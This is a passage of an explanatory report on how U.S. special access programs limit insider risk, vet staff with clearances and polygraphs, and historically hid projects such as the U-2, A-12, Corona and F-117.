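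When SAP information may have been lost, the SAP office must tell the Pentagon's central office within 48 hours, and counterintelligence specialists look for signs of a malicious insider or a foreign intelligence service. Officials may also order an assessment of the damage. Anyone with a clearance who saw the information by accident must sign a statement about it. Officials can also ask someone without a clearance, such as a police officer, to sign, but that person can refuse.

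Much of this depends on people reporting their own mistakes. The threat of suspension probably makes staff more careful, but it could also tempt someone who finds a phone in their bag inside a secure facility to put it back and say nothing.

### How much one insider can expose

Compartments limit the damage from a leak. Suppose a project has 1,000 staff and ten compartments, each holding a tenth of the secrets. Each compartment has 98 people, who know everything in it and nothing in the others. The remaining 20 people are integrators, who see everything so that they can make the parts fit together.

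If 98 percent of a project's staff can each expose a tenth of it and the other 2 percent can expose all of it, a randomly chosen person who betrays the project can expose 11.8 percent of it on average (0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 100%). Without compartments, the figure would be 100 percent.

The cost is that most staff can't discuss their work with each other. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 people. Of these, 47,530 are in the same compartment, and another 19,790 include at least one integrator, who may discuss a compartment's work with its members. Only 67,320 pairs, or 13.5 percent, may talk freely. Adding integrators, with the total staff fixed at 1,000, raises both figures:

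| Integrators | Staff in each compartment | Average share of the project exposed | Pairs who may talk freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 98 | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 95 | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 19.0% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 80 | 28.0% | 42.3% |

Increasing the number of integrators from 20 to 30 would raise the average exposure by 0.9 percentage points and the share of pairs who may talk by nearly 1.8 points. But the average doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the integrators. When there are 20, they make up 2 percent of the staff and account for about 17 percent of the expected loss. When there are 100, they account for more than half.

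A foreign intelligence service would not choose its target at random. If each integrator were ten times as likely as anyone else to be the insider, the average exposure with 20 integrators would be about 25 percent rather than 11.8 percent. If the service recruited an integrator, the compartments would not limit the damage.

System administrators can be an even worse risk than integrators, because an administrator who can read every compartment's files can expose as much without helping the engineers exchange ideas. If ten of the staff in the compartments were administrators with this access, the average exposure would rise from 11.8 to 12.7 percent. The Department of Defense counts computer and security staff against a program's billets, which makes them harder to overlook but doesn't limit how much they can see. Giving each compartment its own administrators and network would limit their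 access, but would require more staff and equipment.

The department also makes broad access easier for people who need it. The central office can group two or more SAPs into a "portfolio" and approve people for the whole group. The briefer may tell someone with access to a portfolio or an entire umbrella where to find the critical information in each compartment, without going through it all. This saves senior staff time, but each such approval adds someone who could expose many compartments.

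## How people are vetted for compartmented work

Compartments limit how much a disloyal employee can reveal. Vetting is supposed to keep such people out of a program and to show when someone already inside has become a risk. If the aircraft engineer has never held a clearance, she needs a background investigation and an official judgment that she can be trusted before anyone can consider her for a special access program (SAP).

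### Investigation and adjudication

The engineer first fills out a long questionnaire, and investigators check her answers against records and other people's accounts. They may look into her jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and any criminal record, and interview her employers, neighbors, friends and family. This description comes from *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a former CIA executive whose own vetting took about six months. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's investigations.

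The depth of the investigation depends on the clearance level. The Department of Defense manual accepts a "moderate tier" investigation for a Secret special access program (SAP) and requires a "high tier" one for a Top Secret SAP. Ordinary clearances at those levels rest on the same investigations, so an engineer joining a SAP is not investigated more deeply. The SAP does add a second review of the results.

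An adjudicator, a government official who did not conduct the investigation, then decides whether she is eligible. The Director of National Intelligence set out thirteen guidelines for this decision in 2017. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign ties, debt, alcohol, drugs, crime, psychological conditions and past handling of protected information, among other things. The adjudicator weighs how serious and how recent a problem is, and whether the person was honest about it, rather than adding up a score. A debt that the engineer has since repaid may not matter much, but lying about it on the questionnaire could disqualify her. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must deny her eligibility.

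### How long a clearance takes

A witness from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House hearing in February 2026 that more than four million people now hold government security clearances, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. Officials have usually published processing times only for the fastest 90 percent of cases, an approach Congress established in 2004.

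The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials, oversees vetting reform across the government. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) has the latest official vetting figures. In the quarter from April to June 2026, the council began reporting on all cases, but so far only for the investigation stage.

| What the figure measures | High risk, including Top Secret | Moderate risk, including Secret |
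|---|---|---|
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Investigation only, fastest 90% of cases, April to June 2026 | 67 days | 49 days |
| Investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days |

The whole process had taken 205 days for Top Secret in the previous quarter, so the improvement was large and sudden. Both whole-process times are still about double the targets of 75 and 40 days.

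Contractors wait longer than the government-wide averages. *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), an article on ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, notes that those averages include a very large number of military recruits. ClearanceJobs also reported DCSA's figures for contractors alone, which average all cases. A first Top Secret clearance took 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, and a first Secret clearance took 197 days. The engineer could therefore wait eight months before her company can nominate her for the compartment in the normal way.

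GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, a third of it by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that did not follow official guidance. Agency officials said they had corrected this for data from fiscal year 2025 onward, but the figures for 2020 to 2024 are a poor baseline for judging progress. The newer figures also differ between reports. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk investigations, while the main report gives 67.

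About 80 percent of federal workers can start after a preliminary decision based on fingerprints, a form that raises no concerns and a few high-yield checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. This doesn't help much with special access programs, which require a final clearance unless a sponsor can show a compelling need for the candidate.

DCSA hopes that AI will speed up the work. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using AI for very small decisions and then passing them to a human. "Months to hours" can't yet describe whole investigations, given the averages for the same quarter. For contractors, adjudication takes longer than investigation, and faster investigations wouldn't shorten it.

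A program can avoid nearly all of this delay by choosing people who already have clearances. Accepting an existing clearance within the Defense Department took about one day on average in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Managers in a hurry therefore have a strong reason to recruit from the defense workforce, even if the best engineer for the job works elsewhere.

### Citizenship and the SAP review

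Candidates for a special access program must be U.S. citizens. A sponsor's letter of compelling need can make up for a missing clearance, but not for missing citizenship. The citizenship rule would be a serious obstacle for an employer with many foreign staff, such as a leading AI company.

The rule is more flexible for dual citizens. The Department of Defense manual treats a dual citizen as an American during the review, although she must declare her other citizenship. Her foreign relatives and friends are also treated as Americans if they hold U.S. citizenship. Security officers may not base a risk assessment solely on someone's nationality or country of origin, and must also consider evidence about threats from foreign intelligence services and threats to the program.

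People who are not U.S. citizens can enter some SAPs, but under separate rules that implement agreements with their governments. They generally don't sign the standard American indoctrination agreement, because the department does not consider them subject to U.S. law. The security agreement for the shared program sets their obligations. This arrangement suits a joint weapons project between allies better than it suits a company that wants to hire one foreign engineer.

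The review for a special access program (SAP) screens people the government has already cleared, and it concentrates on foreign ties. An official who refuses access must record the reasons and send them, with the program security officer's risk assessment, to whoever nominated the person. If a nominee's screening questionnaire reveals something the clearance adjudicators did not know, the nominee's security officer must report it to them. A decision to suspend the nominee's clearance overrides any SAP approval.

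People who already have access to one SAP may get into another more easily. A Joint Force Integration SAP, the kind intended for wider use, must accept the earlier finding of eligibility if the two programs are of the same type and sensitivity, the person needs the access, and nothing new counts against them. Strategic Enabler SAPs, which restrict their secrets to a narrower group, are not required to accept earlier findings and do not. The department also forbids its components from adding their own vetting requirements without approval from the under secretary for intelligence and security.

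### Checks that continue after access

Until recently, investigators repeated a cleared person's background investigation about every five years. Department of Defense rules from 2015 normally required an investigation no more than five years old for SAP access. The 2025 manual dropped that limit for people in continuous vetting, which combines automated record checks with further investigation at set times or after particular events. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

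If the engineer is arrested, an automated check may now alert security staff within days, where the old system might have missed it for years. But someone has to decide whether each alert matters. The number of open cases following up on alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. About 984,000 contractors are enrolled. ClearanceJobs reported that their representatives told officials an unresolved alert can halt someone's move to a SAP, with no deadline for settling it. The Defense Department had planned to have the computer system needed for the next version of continuous vetting fully working in 2019, but DCSA now expects to finish it in 2027 or fiscal year 2028.

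Automated checks find only what leaves a record, so SAPs also rely on people to report on themselves. The engineer must confirm or update her questionnaire answers every year. She must also report a private trip abroad at least 30 days in advance, giving her destination, means of travel and passport details. Official trips require 14 business days' notice. A visit to a foreign embassy in Washington also counts as foreign travel. Counterintelligence staff brief her on threats in the country, and a security officer debriefs her within five business days of her return. She must report any suspicious contact immediately. If she travels without giving notice, she could lose her access.

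Security officers also look for patterns across many trips. They might find, for example, that several people from one program have attended the same overseas conference, which no single report would show.

### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records bodily responses, such as heart rate and breathing, while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts, and sometimes from the person's behavior, whether the answers are truthful.

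Government screening uses two sets of questions. Counterintelligence questions cover spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information and secret foreign contacts. Lifestyle questions cover private conduct, such as drug use, serious crime and lies on security forms. Some intelligence agencies ask applicants both sets.

Under the 2025 Department of Defense manual, everyone with SAP access is subject to counterintelligence polygraphs and to "issue-based" ones, which try to resolve a particular concern. The manual does not provide for lifestyle screening, although an issue-based polygraph could presumably cover private conduct if that were the concern. A program may require a polygraph for entry only if the Deputy Secretary of Defense approves, and it must then require one of every candidate. Officials may not grant or deny access solely on the result of a counterintelligence polygraph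 unless the Deputy Secretary makes an exception.

The department has become stricter with people who refuse a polygraph. They now lose SAP access immediately, at least temporarily, a penalty that the polygraph paragraph in its 2015 personnel rules did not mention. That paragraph barred officials only from granting access on the result alone. The new rule also bars them from denying access on that basis, which gives more protection to people who fail.

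### The evidence on accuracy

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether polygraph tests work, especially for screening employees. Its committee used 57 studies to estimate accuracy. All of them concerned lies about a specific incident, usually a mock crime, and only four also included the kind of general question used in screening. Most of the relevant studies fell below the quality standard that federal science agencies normally require before they fund research. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose if the examiner disbelieves them, and in field studies researchers often could not independently establish who had lied.

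The committee concluded that a polygraph about a specific incident does much better than chance, but is far from perfect, when the people tested are untrained in defeating it. It thought screening was almost certainly less accurate. If the engineer is asked whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, she might worry about a vague remark to her husband and react as if she were lying. Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same responses as deception, and the committee cited evidence that this may affect truthful members of stigmatized groups. It also feared that trained agents of a foreign service could make the test even less accurate.

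To illustrate screening, a National Research Council committee imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, taking a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The committee drew comparison curves at 0.81 and 0.91 when it plotted 52 laboratory datasets, but it considered 0.90 higher than real screening could be expected to reach. The examiner can set the threshold for failure low to catch most spies, or high to spare most loyal employees.

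| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | about 1 in 200 |
| Set to spare the loyal | 2 | 39 | 8 | about 1 in 20 |

If 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and the test's threshold is set to catch spies, 80 percent of the spies and 16 percent of the loyal employees fail. That is eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees, so a failed test raises the chance that someone is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 200. Investigators would have to examine all 1,606 people who failed by other means to find the eight spies. In a compartment of 100 entirely loyal people, about 16 would fail.

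The other threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without testing them would be correct for 99.9 percent. Passing the test at this threshold is also weak evidence of innocence, because it lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245.

The result depends mainly on how rare spies are. Suppose instead that one of ten people with access to a safe has stolen a document from it. A person who fails the same test, set to catch the guilty, would have about a 36 percent chance of being the thief. That is not proof, but it would help investigators decide where to look first. The department's issue-based examinations are therefore easier to defend than routine screening.

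Two of the most damaging American spies passed polygraphs while they were spying. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, passed in 1986 and 1991 before his arrest in 1994. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who worked for Cuba, passed in 1994, seven years before her arrest. Two cases can't establish how often the test misses spies, but they show that a spy who passes can do great damage. Financial checks might have caught Ames sooner, since he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. They would probably have missed Montes, who spied out of political conviction and took little money.

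### The case for screening anyway

Supporters of screening argue that the polygraph is useful even if it is bad at identifying spies. An employee who expects a test may be less likely to leak, and an unsuitable applicant may not apply. People also confess to things during the examination, and investigators can check a confession whatever the charts show. The committee accepted much of this. Based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, it thought polygraphs probably had some value for deterrence and for obtaining admissions.

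That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Agencies would have to compare polygraph exams with equally probing interviews done without the machine to know how much the polygraph contributes. The committee also found no agency with clear, stable criteria for judging the answers to screening questions. If a person admits to something other than what the examiner asked about, one official could count the exam as a success and another as a failure.

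Any deterrent effect also depends on people believing that the test works. The committee warned that this belief could lead officials to relax other safeguards, and that false positives, or the fear of them, could drive skilled people out. Losing skilled people would be a particular problem for a SAP, where replacements with the same expertise might be hard to find and slow to clear.

The committee advised that agencies, if they used polygraph screening at all, should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate in detail, not as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but there was no such second test for the polygraph. The Department of Defense's rule against relying on a counterintelligence polygraph alone is partly in line with this advice. It still allows an official to refuse access based on a failed test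 combined with something minor, such as an old debt or a foreign friend.

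## How a program's existence is hidden, from the U-2 to Corona

To hide that a program exists, managers have to deal with outsiders as well as the people on the access list. The CIA has declassified much of the history of its spy planes and satellites of the 1950s and 1960s, which shows how this was done. Managers needed money that outsiders couldn't trace, a remote place to work, a public explanation for whatever people saw, and a story ready for an accident.

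### Paying for the U-2

The U-2 was a jet that photographed the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet, a height its designers expected to be out of reach of Soviet fighters and missiles. President Eisenhower approved the program in November 1954. He gave it to the CIA rather than the Air Force because he considered a flight over Russia by uniformed Americans legally an act of war.

*The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992) is the agency's own history of the project, written for readers with clearances. The CIA released it to the public in stages, and the 2013 release restored many details about the money and the test site. The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, has a copy of that release.

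At a planning meeting in December 1954, Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the U-2, asked who would pay for the airframes, and everyone looked at him. The money came from the CIA's reserve for covert activities, after Eisenhower let the agency use $35 million of it. A 1949 law allowed the CIA's director, alone among government employees, to commit federal money without vouchers, the records that normally account for public spending. Unvouchered funds also let the agency skip competitive bidding, so fewer companies learned of the project, and let Lockheed, the manufacturer, buy most supplies without public tenders.

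In February 1955 Bissell wrote a check for $1.25 million and mailed it to the home of Lockheed's chief engineer, Kelly Johnson. *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013) describes the incident. It is a collection from the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents. The Air Force diverted engines from its existing orders for the project, because a separate engine contract might have exposed it.

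Lockheed asked for $26 million for 20 aircraft, a trainer and spares, but the CIA held the contract to $22.5 million. The final bill for the 20 aircraft was $18,977,597 including profit, about 16 percent below the contract price. The bill did not cover the engines or the cameras. Lockheed saved money by reusing tooling from its F-104 fighter, so the low price is weak evidence that secret purchasing is cheaper.

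### The Skunk Works

Johnson built the U-2 in the Skunk Works, a restricted workshop in Burbank, California, that Lockheed had set up in the 1940s to develop an early jet fighter. He took 25 engineers off other projects and could not tell their supervisors why. The team grew to 81 people, and its working week rose from 45 hours to 65.

Engineers and draftsmen sat within 50 feet of the assembly line. When mechanics had trouble building a part, the engineers met them at a drafting table, usually found a solution within hours, and penciled the change onto the drawing. Johnson later wrote his methods down as a list of rules. One required managers to restrict the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner". Others called for few reports, a small project office on the customer's side, and strict control of outsiders' access. Small teams can be fast as well as discreet,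 so it is hard to tell how much the secrecy itself contributed to the speed.

Bissell ran the government's side in a similar way. His project had its own contract, finance, communications and security staff, so its staff rarely had to explain their work to the rest of the CIA. The CIA filled only 92 of the 357 positions in the project's 1955 staffing plan. Contractors filled 156 and the Air Force 109.

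Even ordinary purchases could give the project away. Johnson ordered altimeters that read up to 80,000 feet from a company whose instruments stopped at 45,000. CIA security officers briefed a few of the company's officials and invented a story that the altimeters were for experimental rocket planes. Staff called the aircraft "articles" and the pilots "drivers" in messages. Two Air Force officers listed the plane as a utility aircraft and named it U-2, because a reconnaissance label would have revealed its purpose.

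### Groom Lake

Lockheed couldn't test the plane in a city. According to Merlin's *Groom Lake Timeline*, Bissell and his Air Force liaison reviewed fifty possible sites and found none secure enough. In April 1955 they flew over Nevada with Johnson and spotted an old airstrip beside Groom Lake, a dry lakebed next to the Atomic Energy Commission's nuclear proving ground. The commission agreed to add the land to its territory, and Eisenhower approved the addition, which maps labeled Area 51.

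Johnson disliked the location because fallout from above-ground nuclear tests drifted toward it. He accepted it because the commission's security restrictions would help keep the public from seeing the work, according to the Nevada Aerospace Hall of Fame's *It's No Secret*. The CIA didn't have to invent a reason for keeping people away, because the public already knew why the government restricted access to a nuclear test site.

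The base was ready by July 1955. The project flew workers in from Burbank on Monday mornings and home on Friday evenings to avoid drawing attention to their movements. In November one of these flights crashed in the U-2 program's deadliest accident, killing all 14 people aboard, including the project's security officer and four of his staff.

The first U-2 lifted off by accident during a taxi test on August 1, 1955. Its official first flight was on August 8, about seven and a half months after the CIA gave Lockheed its initial contract.

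### The weather story and its failure

Before sending the planes abroad, Bissell's staff needed an explanation for a jet with a glider's wings, and they chose weather research. In May 1956 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research agency, announced that Air Force weather crews would fly a new Lockheed plane at up to 55,000 feet to study the jet stream, clouds and cosmic rays. The announcement understated the plane's altitude by at least 15,000 feet. The first unit to go overseas was called the "1st Weather Reconnaissance Squadron, Provisional". The word "Provisional" was useful because provisional Air Force units did not have to report to higher headquarters.

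Weather research was an odd cover story for the U-2, because it had just failed to hide another program. In January and February 1956 the Air Force released 516 balloons carrying cameras toward the Soviet Union and its neighbors, and described them as weather research. Soviet officials displayed captured gasbags and cameras in Moscow, and Eisenhower stopped the project. Bissell's staff began writing the U-2 story that same month.

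The staff also prepared statements for the loss of a plane over hostile territory. In June 1956 James Killian and Edwin Land, two outside scientists who advised the government, argued that if a plane went down, the United States should admit to the flights and say that it made them "to guard against surprise attack". Officials set the idea aside and never returned to it. They planned to keep to the weather story even if the Soviets captured the pilot.

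The Soviets tracked the U-2 from its first mission, according to *Archangel* (Robarge, 2012), a history by the CIA's chief historian. A CIA study in May 1956 had concluded that Soviet radar would probably detect the plane but would struggle to follow it consistently, and Bissell and his colleagues still hoped that the flights might go unnoticed. Flights over the Soviet Union began that July, and Moscow soon protested. For nearly four years, Soviet officials knew more about the flights than most members of Congress. Only four legislators had received an official briefing, compared with the dozen who may now learn the details of a waived SAP.

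On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. American officials assumed he had died. NASA, which had replaced the aeronautics committee, announced that a weather plane flying from Turkey was missing after its pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen. On May 5 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his forces had shot down an American plane, but did not mention that the pilot was alive. NASA then repeated the weather story in more detail. On May 7 Khrushchev revealed that he had Powers and film from the plane's camera.

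The State Department admitted that day that the plane had probably been on an intelligence flight, but denied that anyone in Washington had authorized the flight. Eisenhower took responsibility on May 11, and a summit in Paris collapsed the following week. A Soviet court tried Powers in public. Eisenhower ended flights over the Soviet Union, and the House Armed Services Committee received its first briefing on the program.

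The cover story depended on Soviet officials having no proof, and NASA added details without knowing what proof they had. Killian and Land's plan might also have damaged the summit, since it meant admitting to illegal flights, but it would have spared Eisenhower from being caught lying about them.

### The A-12 spy plane grows too large to hide

The CIA hired Lockheed again to build a successor, the A-12 spy plane, known to project staff as OXCART. It was to fly at more than three times the speed of sound, at around 90,000 feet. Johnson accepted the job on condition that the two sides work exactly as they had on the U-2.

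This time the same methods produced an aircraft that was late and over budget. The contract of February 1960 covered 12 planes for $96.6 million. By October 1961, when the CIA cut the order to 10 planes, it had spent $136 million and expected to pay over $161 million. The A-12 officially first flew on April 30, 1962, a year late. In November 1963, CIA director John McCone told President Lyndon Johnson that the program had cost $400 million and needed $300 million more, a total that also covered Air Force versions of the plane. The A-12 was much harder to build than the U-2 because friction with the air would heat most of its skin to 500 degrees Fahrenheit or more, so Lockheed had to make it mostly of titanium, some of which it obtained covertly from the Soviet Union.

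The size of the A-12 project made it harder to hide. Nearly 8,000 people worked on the plane and its variants at the peak of production. The population of the test site passed 1,800, and three flights a day brought in workers. Because the plane was too secret to fly from the factory to the test site, Lockheed trucked it in a crate 35 feet wide, and crews had to remove road signs and trim trees along the route. When a Greyhound bus scraped one of the crates, project managers quickly paid nearly $5,000 for the damage to avoid an insurance or legal inquiry.

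In September 1961 the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, visited the site and reported that it appeared "extremely vulnerable" to unauthorized observation, including from the air. His memo is in Richelson (2013), a second National Security Archive collection, on the aircraft tested at Area 51. Bissell agreed with Kirkpatrick and wanted to know why the CIA had not yet removed the people who owned property nearby. The following April another official suggested having an American spy satellite photograph the base to see what the Soviets might learn from one of theirs.

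At full speed the A-12 needed at least 86 miles to turn, so it could not stay inside the restricted area and flew over large parts of the surrounding country. Residents complained of sonic booms, and airline crews saw the plane. Air defense commanders had arranged for their radar stations not to report very fast aircraft. The original cover story was that the project was building an interceptor, but soon after the first flights officials said it was building a system for launching satellites.

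In May 1963 an A-12 stalled and crashed, and its pilot ejected. He was wearing an ordinary flight suit, so he didn't have to explain a pressure suit to whoever found him. Officials told the press that the plane was an F-105, a standard fighter-bomber, and made witnesses sign secrecy agreements.

By then the Pentagon worried that it could not publicly explain the Air Force's spending on its versions of the plane. Some officials proposed announcing the interceptor version, since this would reveal nothing about spying. Others, including Killian and Land, replied that disclosing any version would help the Soviets develop countermeasures, and at first they got their way. But test flights became more frequent, and the editor of *Aviation Week* let officials know that he would not let another publication report the story first. The government could either announce the plane on its own terms or wait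 for a crash or a leak to reveal it.

On February 29, 1964, the White House announced an experimental aircraft called the "A-11". The announcement disclosed part of the program and served as a new cover story. The A-11 was an earlier design that the government had rejected, and the planes the public saw were Air Force interceptors called YF-12As. The announcement placed them at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where there were none. Crews rushed two there from the secret site, and the planes were still so hot when they entered the hangar that they set off the fire extinguishers.

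The A-12 kept flying in Nevada, and the CIA's role remained classified, although many people guessed it. Anyone who saw the plane now had an official explanation that was close to the truth. But Soviet officials also learned that the United States had an aircraft that could fly at more than 2,000 miles an hour above 70,000 feet.

The announcement also created a problem, because the president had ordered a public attempt on the world speed record. CIA leaders refused to use an A-12, since observers might notice how it differed from the YF-12A interceptor. A YF-12A set the record in May 1965. The CIA released hundreds of documents on the A-12 in 2007.

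### Corona and the Discoverer story

Corona was a series of satellites that photographed the Soviet Union and returned the film to Earth in capsules. The CIA and the Air Force ran it jointly. Officials publicly canceled an Air Force plan for this kind of satellite in 1958, then revived the idea in secret.

Corona's managers could hide the camera but not the rocket launches, so they needed a public program to explain them. They called it Discoverer and presented it as a test of satellite engineering and biology. Some of the biology was real. Discoverer III carried four mice, which died when the rocket failed to reach orbit in June 1959.

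The launches failed for a year and a half. Some rockets did not reach orbit, cameras malfunctioned, and capsules came down in the wrong place or disappeared. To the public, it looked like an unlucky research program, and officials could not explain why they kept paying for it. After a dozen failures, Discoverer XIII returned a capsule in August 1960. The capsule held an American flag rather than film, and Eisenhower displayed it at the White House.

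A week later an Air Force plane caught the film capsule from Discoverer XIV in midair near Hawaii. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights over the country combined. Corona took more than 800,000 photographs before it ended in 1972. Its early film helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than American officials had feared. In September 1961 U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for them.

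Soviet officials quickly understood what the American satellites were for. They objected to them at the United Nations until 1963, but stopped after their own photographic satellites began working. American newspapers wrote about spy satellites too, but the government did not officially admit to photographing other countries from space until President Jimmy Carter did so in 1978. The remaining secrets were mainly technical, such as how much detail the photographs showed. Even in 1992, Pedlow and Welzenbach, writing at the Secret level, could describe satellites only in very general terms. President Bill Clinton ordered the release of Corona's photographs in February 1995.

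Corona's cover story lasted longer than the U-2's weather story, partly because a satellite had no pilot to capture. Once both governments had spy satellites, neither had much reason to expose the other's. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union broke international law, while the law on satellites was unsettled and later came to accept them.

### What the government has since admitted

The CIA handed Area 51 to the Air Force in the late 1970s, when it was being used to develop stealth aircraft. By the mid-1990s the base was widely known, and a threatened lawsuit over environmental harm risked exposing what happened there. In January 1996 President Clinton told congressional leaders that he had exempted the Air Force's "operating location near Groom Lake" from waste laws that might force it to disclose secrets. President George W. Bush issued a similar exemption in 2003. The government had therefore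 acknowledged the base years before it released the CIA's account of its origins.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), Jeffrey Richelson, who edited the National Security Archive collections, first read the CIA's history in 2002 and found that the agency had apparently removed every mention of Area 51. He asked for a new copy in 2005 and received one, with the name restored, in 2013. By then the deletions protected very little, since unclassified maps showed the area's outline, according to the history. The agency now discusses the name's origin on public web pages, including *Area 51 and the Accidental Test Flight*.

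According to the same history, officials let false ideas spread. At dusk, a U-2 could still be in sunlight when an airliner far below it was in darkness, and pilots reported bright objects higher than any known plane could fly. Air Force investigators could often match these reports to U-2 flight logs, but they were not allowed to tell the people who had sent them. The history attributes more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through most of the 1960s to the U-2 and the A-12, but it gives no count to support this, so the share could easily be exaggerated.

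Newer reports describe officials inventing stories about aliens as well as leaving rumors uncorrected. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a retired Air Force colonel had told Pentagon investigators he gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51 in the 1980s. He said he did it to draw attention away from the stealth aircraft being tested nearby.

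The newspaper also reported that for decades some new commanders of secret Air Force programs received a fake briefing about a project to copy alien technology, apparently as a hazing ritual. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that investigators had found fake classified materials about extraterrestrials. The commanders had to sign agreements never to discuss the project, and some reportedly still believed in it decades later.

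## The F-117 stealth fighter from prototype to disclosure

The F-117 was a single-seat attack aircraft that Lockheed designed to be very hard to detect on radar. The Air Force called it a fighter, although it carried no weapons for fighting other aircraft. It flew for more than seven years before the government admitted it existed. The Air Force hid it by approving and briefing each person individually, and by using a remote base, cover aircraft and a classified budget. Some of these measures worked much better than others.

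### An idea from an open Soviet paper

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the ones that bounce back. An object's radar cross section is how large it appears to the radar, which can be very different from its real size. Flat panels set at the right angles reflect most of the waves away from the radar. The edges of the panels also scatter waves, so a designer has to account for both effects to predict the radar cross section.

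In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how edges affect radar reflections. According to Richelson, whose collection on Area 51 includes the work, the Soviet air force neither classified it nor used it. The U.S. Air Force produced an unclassified translation in 1971. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed's Skunk Works, realized that the method could be used to calculate a wing's total radar reflection accurately by combining the reflections from its surface and edge. Ben Rich, who headed the Skunk Works, later called this the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth. Engineers could still do the calculation only for simple shapes, so they built the F-117 from flat facets.

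Anyone could read the theory, but secrecy could still conceal that an American company had found a use for it and how well the resulting aircraft worked.

### Have Blue and the decision to hide it

In 1975 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, gave Lockheed and Northrop contracts to develop aircraft that would be hard to detect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stealth was a gamble 50 years ago. It’s still a good bet*. Lockheed won the contest to build a prototype, code-named Have Blue. It built two demonstrators, each about 40 percent smaller than the later F-117, for about $35 million in total. The first flew on December 1, 1977. Both crashed during testing, but by then they had shown that an aircraft could be made hard to detect.

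Early stealth research had ordinary classification. For example, a 1975 Boeing paper on how an aircraft's shape affects its radar signature was classified Secret. As Have Blue progressed, the government moved its management from DARPA to an Air Force special projects office to improve security, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

William Perry, the under secretary of defense in charge of research, described the program's expansion in a press statement, *World War II Demonstrated the Decisive Role That Air Power Can Play* (Perry, 1980). By the summer of 1977, he said, officials had concluded that they could build aircraft that no existing air defense system could successfully engage. They increased investment about tenfold, started several high-priority programs to apply the technology, and classified the effort's very existence. They imposed this secrecy before the first demonstrator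 had flown, because of what they expected it to do.

### Senior Trend

The Air Force awarded Lockheed the contract to develop a full-size aircraft on November 16, 1978. The program's code name was Senior Trend. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) dates the decision to December, but it also says the aircraft took 31 months to fly. The first flight was on June 18, 1981, so the November date must be right.

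The Skunk Works saved time by using parts from other aircraft. The F-117's engines came from the Navy's F/A-18 fighter, its flight controls from the F-16, its navigation system from the B-52 bomber and its brakes from a Gulfstream business jet. Lockheed also began production before finishing development, and the Air Force began training pilots before they had an aircraft to fly. The first squadron was ready for operations on October 26, 1983.

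This haste caused problems. Lockheed kept making improvements during production, so each aircraft was slightly different, and pilots wanted to know which one they would be flying each night. The first production aircraft crashed on takeoff in 1982 because its pitch and yaw controls had been mixed up, though the Lockheed test pilot survived. A later account dates the crash to June, but the Pentagon gave no date when it admitted to the accident in 1988.

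Lockheed built 59 production aircraft and five prototypes, according to Lockheed Martin's *F-117 Nighthawk Fast Facts* (2019). It delivered the last one in July 1990. The government did not publish the cost until that April, and the figures it released can be confusing:

| What the figure covers | Total | Per aircraft, for 59 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | $4.27 billion | $72 million |
| Development and procurement | $6.26 billion | $106 million |
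| Development, procurement and construction | $6.56 billion | $111 million |

The Air Force also gave a "unit cost" of $42.6 million. For 59 aircraft, that comes to only $2.5 billion, so it must leave out all of the development spending and a large part of procurement. The press reports of the release did not give an original estimate, so they don't show whether Lockheed kept to its budget.

### The announcement of 1980

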